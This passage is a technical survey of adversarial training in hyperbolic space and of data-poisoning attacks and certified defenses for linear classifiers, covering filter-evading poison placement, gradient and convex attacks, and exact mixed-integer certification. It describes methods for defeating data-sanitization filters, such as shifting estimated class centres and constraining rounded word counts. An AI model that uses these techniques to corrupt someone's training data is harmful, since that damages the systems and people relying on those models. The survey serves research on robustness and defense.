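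Second, the tangent gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the damage. Suppose a point lies at distance 3 from the origin, the boundary passes through the origin at right angles to the line from the origin to the point, $\rho = 0.5$, and $w^\top G w = 1$. If the point is correctly classified, the plain margin is 10.0 and the true worst case is 6.1, but the tangent gives 5.0, which overstates the damage. If the point is misclassified, the plain margin is −10.0 and the true worst case is −17.0, but the tangent gives −15.1, which understates it.

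### Adversarial training in hyperbolic balls

Weber, Zaheer and colleagues (2020), in *Robust large-margin learning in hyperbolic space*, had already trained classifiers against an adversary who may move each point by a hyperbolic distance of at most $\alpha$ in any direction. The limit is the same for the root and the leaves. Their method perturbs points to attack the current classifier, takes a gradient step on the perturbed points and rescales the weights.

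They find each attack by searching over one coordinate of the perturbed point and solving for the rest. A simple formula would also work. A move of length $\alpha$ can't reduce the distance to the boundary by more than $\alpha$, and moving straight towards the boundary reduces it by exactly that much. If $m$ is the clean plain margin, the worst-case plain margin is therefore

$$\sqrt{w^\top G w}\;\sinh(\delta - \alpha) \;=\; m\cosh\alpha - \sinh\alpha\,\sqrt{m^2 + w^\top G w} .$$

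This is the hyperbolic counterpart of subtracting $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$.

Weber and colleagues trained classifiers to separate two classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose labels form a hierarchy. They used 1,648 positive and 1,287 negative examples and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A larger $\alpha$ raised the robust training loss but gave a larger geometric margin. The run with $\alpha = 0$ stood in for Cho and colleagues' training method.

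The theory is less secure than the experiment. Weber and colleagues state that if the best classifier has geometric margin $\gamma$, their method reaches a margin of at least $\gamma/\cosh\alpha$ in a polynomial number of steps. The proof uses a lemma that the best classifier also separates all the attacked points by at least $\gamma/\cosh\alpha$. But an attack can move a point directly towards the best classifier's boundary, which leaves a distance of only $\gamma - \alpha$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this distance is 0.5, while the lemma's lower bound is 0.89.

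*Highly Scalable and Provably Accurate Classification in Poincare Balls* (2021) reports counterexamples to the claimed convergence of the earlier paper's hyperbolic perceptron. That perceptron is a simpler method that adds or subtracts each misclassified point and rescales.

Two points on a line are enough for a counterexample, one at position 0 with label +1 and the other at position 0.764 with label −1. If the boundary starts at −0.223 and everything to its left counts as positive, the first update moves it to 0.987. The second moves it back to −0.223, and the cycle repeats forever. The cycle is unstable, so a slightly different start escapes it, but the theorem has no exception for particular starting points. *Highly Scalable and Provably Accurate Classification in Poincare Balls* gives a different perceptron and proves that it makes only finitely many updates on separable data.

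### An exact method for separable data

The worst-case formula also shows that the original problem is easier than it looks. A classifier has geometric margin at least $r$ exactly when no movement of up to $r$ can make any training point cross the boundary. In terms of the weights, this means

$$y_i(w * x_i) \;\ge\; \tanh(r)\,\sqrt{(w * x_i)^2 + w^\top G w} \qquad\text{for every } i .$$

The expression under the root is the squared length of a vector that depends linearly on $w$, so for a fixed $r$ the condition is convex. A standard solver can check whether any $w$ satisfies it while keeping every plain margin at least 1. If one does, a geometric margin of $r$ is achievable and the next test uses a larger $r$; otherwise, the next test uses a smaller $r$. Twenty tests shrink the range of possible values of $r$ by a factor of about a million.

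Acharya, Gezalyan and Mount (2026), in *Classifiers in High Dimensional Hilbert Metrics*, developed this approach for a related family of spaces. The Hilbert metric defines distances inside any bounded convex region, and hyperbolic space is the case where the region is a round ball. They consider regions with flat sides, where the set of points within distance $r$ of a training point also has flat sides. Each test is a linear program that checks whether one boundary can separate all of these sets by label. They prove that the total running time is polynomial in the number of points, sides and dimensions. For the round ball, the condition with $\tanh(r)$ is the corresponding test.

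On separable data such as tree 1, this method would find the best geometric margin to any chosen accuracy without PGD, an SDP or a moment relaxation. That margin would also be a reference value for judging all three.

It doesn't solve the version that allows errors, which is the one needed for most real datasets. For that version, Acharya and colleagues propose a linear program that penalizes points that cross the boundary, but the best trade-off between errors and geometric margin could lie at any radius, so their method has to try every radius on a grid. For an accuracy of 0.001 over a range of 10, that takes about 10,000 linear programs, compared with 14 for separable data.

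## Bounding the damage from altered training data

An adversary who can add or change training examples doesn't have to perturb any input later, because the trained classifier is already wrong. A spammer can carry out this attack, called data poisoning, by sending messages that a filter will later learn from. Even for a linear classifier on raw inputs, the dual-norm formula doesn't bound the damage from poisoning, because it assumes fixed weights and here the weights depend on what the adversary does.

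### The two-level problem

Let $D$ be the clean training set with $n$ examples, $P$ the $q$ examples that the adversary adds, and $F$ the set of examples that a filter for outliers lets through. The adversary solves

$$\max_{P \subseteq F,\;|P| = q} \; L_{\text{test}}(\hat w) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P} \ell(y\,w^\top x).$$

Here $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on new, clean data. The inner problem is ordinary training, which is convex for the hinge and logistic losses. The outer problem is not convex, because a small change in $P$ can change the weights abruptly.

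One feature is enough to show this. Suppose ten clean examples each have a feature equal to their label $y$, and the adversary adds one example with feature $-ty$. With the hinge loss, training minimises

$$10\max\{0, 1-w\} + \max\{0, 1+tw\}.$$

When $t$ is below 10, the clean examples determine the weight, which is 1, and their loss is 0. Once $t$ exceeds 10, the weight becomes $-1/t$, so the classifier gets every clean example wrong and their average loss is $1 + 1/t$. The adversary's objective is therefore flat at 0, jumps to about 1.1 at $t = 10$, and then falls. PGD started at $t = 4$ never moves because the gradient there is zero.

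### A bound for a fixed filter

The adversary maximises the test loss while the learner minimises the training loss. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, make the problem tractable by giving both sides the same objective:

$$L_{\text{test}}(\hat w) \;\approx\; \frac1n\sum_{D}\ell \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{D\cup P}\ell .$$

The first step requires the training set to be large enough, and the weights small enough, for training and test losses to agree. The second holds because a loss is never negative. The argument also depends on the clean examples removed by the filter having little effect on the classifier.

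The adversary now maximises, over $P$, the same quantity that the learner minimises over $w$. Letting the adversary move last can only raise the value, so

$$\max_{P\subseteq F}\,\min_w\, \frac1n\sum_{D\cup P}\ell \;\le\; \min_w U(w), \qquad U(w) = \frac1n\sum_{D}\ell(y\,w^\top x) + \frac qn \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(y\,w^\top x).$$

For a fixed $w$, the adversary does best by placing all $q$ examples at the single worst point, so only one maximum remains. $U$ is convex in $w$ for any filter, and its value at any $w$ is an upper bound on the combined loss.

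The filter combines a ball and a slab. The ball limits how far an example may lie from its class's centre, and the slab limits that distance along the line between the two class centres. Finding the worst point means minimising a linear function over the intersection of the ball and the slab, which is a small convex problem.

The algorithm that minimises $U$ also produces an attack. In each of $q$ rounds, it finds the worst point for the current weights, adds that point to the attack, and takes a gradient step on the weights. The gap between the attack's combined loss and the best upper bound is at most the average regret, which measures how much worse the sequence of weights did than the best fixed weights in hindsight. With suitable step sizes, the average regret is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt q$.

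So the attack's combined loss matches the bound when the loss is convex, the adversary can't influence the filter, and there are many poisoned examples. The clean loss can be much lower, so the bound is a good measure of damage only if the classifier ends up fitting the poisoned examples. If the filter in the one-feature example limits $t$ to 4, the bound is 0.5. The attack $t = 4$ reaches it, but all of that loss comes from the poisoned example, and the clean loss is still 0. If the filter allows $t$ up to 12, the bound is 1.1 and the adversary can get the clean loss as close to 1.1 as it likes.

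### Results with known class centres

Steinhardt and colleagues tested two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains handwritten 1s and 7s, with 13,007 training examples of 784 pixels each. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, with 1,800 training examples, each described by 2,048 features from a neural network. The researchers first gave the filter the true class centres, which a real defender wouldn't know.

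The hinge loss is at least 1 on every error, so a bound on the average loss is also a bound on the error rate. With poisoned examples equal to 30% of the clean ones, the bounds were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. None of the attempted attacks pushed the test error above 4%. Except when there were few poisoned examples, the classifier fitted them almost perfectly, so the clean loss nearly reached the bound.

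They also ran gradient descent on the positions of the poisoned examples. It did consistently worse than the attack derived from the bound and seemed to get stuck in local optima, much as PGD does in the one-feature example.

Text was easier to attack. On IMDB, a collection of 25,000 reviews with 89,527 word features, 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. Word counts must be whole numbers, so the bound came from a relaxation that allows fractional counts, and the attack came from rounding them. A large gap remained between the bound and the attack.

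### Why seven vectors are enough

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may include poison. The adversary can then use some poisoned examples to move the filter and let others through, so one worst point is no longer enough. For a two-class support vector machine, which trains with the hinge loss, the problem still has a small form:

1. The hinge loss is linear for margins below 1 and zero above. If two poisoned examples have the same label and lie on the same side of this kink, the adversary can replace both with their weighted average. The class centre and the average loss stay the same, and the average still passes the filter because the filter's region is convex.
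2. This leaves at most four distinct poisoned points, two per class.
3. The loss and the filter's conditions depend only on inner products between seven vectors: the four points, the two clean class centres and the weights $w$.
4. Once the share of poison at each point is fixed, everything is linear in these inner products. The search becomes an SDP over a 7 × 7 matrix.

The matrix has 28 distinct entries, however many features the data have.

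For fixed shares, the SDP is also exact. The earlier relaxations were loose because they replaced single numbers with vectors, but here the unknowns are already vectors. Steinhardt and colleagues show how to recover actual poisoned points from any feasible matrix, provided that the feature space has at least four dimensions perpendicular to the class centres and $w$, which is always true with seven or more features.

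The method's weakness is how it chooses the shares, four numbers that add up to 1. It samples them at random and keeps the highest value it finds. Sampling can miss the worst shares, so this value may be too low to be a strict upper bound. The attack and the bound are also no longer guaranteed to meet, because the average of two poisoned sets that pass the filter may not pass it.

As attacks, the results were strong:

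| | MNIST-1-7 | Dogfish |
|---|---|---|
| Test error without poison | 1% | 1% |
| Bound with true centres, 30% poison | 7% | 10% |
| Test error with estimated centres, 30% poison | 40% | 22% |

On MNIST-1-7, the attack put almost all the poison in one place. This moved the estimated centre of one class and rotated the slab, which allowed the poison to lie far beyond the other class's centre. With at most 5% poison, the highest training loss was 0.12, so small amounts of poison did little harm even with estimated centres.

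### Gradient steps on the poisoned examples

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, returned to the two-level problem and attacked it directly with projected gradient steps. The difficulty is that a poisoned example $x$ affects the test loss only through the trained weights. Differentiating the condition that training has converged gives

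$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial x} = -\,g^\top H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w\,\partial x},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the test loss with respect to the weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. After each step, the attack projects the poisoned examples back onto the filter's region, updates the filter and retrains. Because the second derivative of the hinge loss is zero almost everywhere, the attack uses a smoothed version.

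Koh and colleagues prove that for support vector machines and logistic regression with a fixed, convex filter, any weights that a poisoned set can produce are also reachable with copies of just two examples, one per class, if fractional copies are allowed. An attacker therefore doesn't need to move hundreds of poisoned examples, which would be slow.

For text, the attack first allows fractional word counts and then rounds each one at random. A count of 0.1 becomes 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise, which preserves the average. But rounding makes the example longer. A thousand counts of 0.1 have a squared length of 10 before rounding and 100 on average afterwards, so an example that passed the ball filter may fail it once rounded. The remedy is to limit the expected squared length after rounding. For a single count $x$, the expected square is

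$$\max_{k = 0, 1, 2, \dots}\; (2k+1)\,x - k(k+1),$$

which joins the squares of neighbouring whole numbers with straight lines. The ball constraint thus becomes a set of linear constraints, and in practice these also tend to produce counts that are nearly whole numbers already.

On the Enron spam dataset, 3% poison raised the test error from 3% to 21%. A basic version of the attack, without the linear constraints, the smoothing or the concentrated examples, never raised it above 10%. The same amount of poison raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and barely affected MNIST-1-7, in line with the 2017 bounds for small amounts of poison.

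At 30% poisoning on MNIST-1-7, the gradient attack added 7.5 percentage points to the test error, or only 1.1 points if it didn't update the filter as it ran. The attack from the 7 × 7 SDP added 39 points, so testing only the gradient attack would have missed most of the damage. Koh and colleagues say that poor step sizes or starting points might explain the difference.

Convex optimisation also produced a faster attack. The adversary first picks the weights that the learner should end up with. For a fixed split of the poisoned examples between the classes, the condition that training stops at those weights is linear in the examples, so a convex solver can find them. On Enron, this attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds on two processor cores, while the gradient attack took 286 minutes with a graphics card. It was also fast enough for IMDB, where 3% poison raised the error to 27.8%. This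 is higher than the 23% from 2017, so part of the earlier gap may have come from a weak attack, although the filters differed.

### Encoding the whole training run

None of these methods solves the two-level problem exactly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) solves it exactly for small linear models by writing every gradient step of training into one optimisation problem. The unknowns are the altered examples, a binary variable for each example that records whether the adversary changed it, and the weights after every step. Other binary variables record which side of the hinge each example is on and which test examples the final classifier gets wrong.

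A branch-and-bound solver then searches for attacks and tightens an upper bound, which stays valid even if the solver runs out of time. The time limit was one hour with eight threads.

| Dataset | Training and test examples | Features | Adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 80 and 20 | 4 | Replaces 8 examples | Worst case found and proved |
| Diabetes (regression) | 320 and 89 | 10 | Shifts 50 target values by up to 0.5 | Worst case found and proved |
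| Halfmoons (synthetic) | 100 and 40 | 9, from 2 inputs | Changes labels | Proved for at most 5 changes |

These problems are tiny. There are about 79 million ways to change up to five of 100 labels, and with a model this small, trying them all might be feasible, though slow. Part of the method is a search that retrains the model on many candidate sets of labels at once. For about four changes or fewer, it can prove the answer by trying every set.

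Earlier methods scale better but give much looser bounds. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the set of weights that training could reach and carries these bounds from one gradient step to the next. On the small 2026 problems, methods of this kind certified 0% accuracy.

The exact certificates assume fixed starting weights and a fixed order of the training examples, so a run with a different random seed needs a new certificate. The experiments also include no gradient attack, although it would have been easy to measure how far one falls short of the known worst case.

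### Logistic regression trained to the optimum

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, study a learner that exactly minimises the logistic loss plus $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. The adversary adds examples with fixed labels and chooses their features, each between 0 and 1, to maximise the loss on the clean training data.

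Training has converged when the gradient is zero. If $\theta_i = -y_i w^\top x_i$ is the negative of the margin, this condition reads

$$2\lambda w = \sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_i}} .$$

The curved equation for $\alpha_i$ is awkward for a solver. Costa and colleagues replace it using the inequality

$$\log(1+e^{\theta}) + \alpha\log\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log(1-\alpha) \;\ge\; \alpha\theta,$$

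which is an equality only when $\alpha$ has the right value. It's therefore enough to require that the gaps in this inequality, summed over all examples, are at most zero. Multiplying the first condition by $w$ shows that $-\sum_i \alpha_i\theta_i = 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, which turns the sum of the gaps into a convex function.

One more substitution, $h = \alpha x$ for each poisoned example, makes the zero-gradient condition linear. The only non-convex constraints left are $\alpha\theta = -y\,w^\top h$, one per poisoned example. The solver bounds each product in these constraints with linear inequalities, then tightens the bounds by splitting the ranges of the variables. With 69 poisoned messages of 58 features each, there are still 4,071 products to bound.

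The tests used eight datasets of 214 to 4,601 examples, with 30% of each used for training and poison equal to 5% to 20% of the training set. They compared the new form with the original conditions, each with two sets of limits on the variables. All 128 runs reached the one-hour time limit without a proven optimum. The gap between the best known attack and the bound was 4.2% to 78.3% with the new form and 4.2% to 227% with the original conditions. With the original conditions, the solver never improved on a simple closed-form bound.

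These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. The table shows four datasets with 5% poison. A classifier that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of 0.693 per example.

| Dataset | Best attack, total loss | New bound | Gap | New bound per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smarket (stock market direction) | 262.0 | 272.9 | 4.2% | 0.73 |
| Spambase (spam) | 913.0 | 967.4 | 6.0% | 0.70 |
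| Banknote (forgeries) | 210.0 | 248.6 | 18.4% | 0.60 |
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 45.6 | 73.8 | 62.0% | 0.36 |

Smarket has the smallest gap because the classifier is only 51% accurate even without poison, so the adversary can do little further damage. Biopsy has the largest gap but the most useful bound, though even this bound only weakly limits the number of errors. Each error adds at least 0.693 to the loss, so a total loss of 73.8 allows up to 106 errors on 205 training examples. The attacks found by a local solver lowered test accuracy on Biopsy by only 1.4 percentage points.

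That local solver ran from five random starts, which took under a second on average for every dataset except Spambase, where it took between 8 and 68 seconds. At 5% poison, its attacks lowered accuracy by 13 points on Banknote and 26 on Spambase. Costa and colleagues didn't run a gradient attack either, so we can't tell from the experiments whether PGD would have found equally good attacks.

### Changing labels to control one prediction

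Some adversaries care about a single prediction, such as the decision on their own loan application, and can change only training labels. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the label the adversary wants. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

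Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum number of label changes needed to give a test point the desired label. To find one, Gupta and colleagues add many copies of the test point with that label to the training set, train a classifier, and count the original examples it gets wrong. Changing the labels of those examples is enough. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, solve an integer program for each part, and add the results. This is a relaxation because each part may use a different classifier.

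On average, computing the upper bound took under two minutes per test point, and computing the lower bound took under four. The table shows averages over test points for four of the 15 datasets. The last column is the share of test points that received the desired label after retraining on the changed data.

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
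| Handwritten 4s and 0s | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| SST (film reviews, word counts) | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The lower bound applies only to a learner that fits every training label. Ordinary support vector machines and logistic regression tolerate training errors, so fewer changes may be enough to alter their predictions. On the film reviews, most of the 1,758 changes probably involve reviews that no linear classifier fits anyway. IP-Relabel, an earlier method that uses derivatives to estimate each example's influence, needed only 67 changes on average for this dataset, and retraining gave 61% of the test points the desired label.

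The upper bound guarantees that a suitable classifier exists, but the learner may choose another one that fits the same labels, which would explain the 17% for handwritten digits. So for an ordinary learner, an attack that works after retraining proves that the prediction is vulnerable, but the lower bound doesn't prove that it's safe. The mixed-integer method of Sosnin and colleagues could prove that it's safe, since its objective can also target a single test point, but so far only for training sets of about a hundred examples and a handful of label changes.
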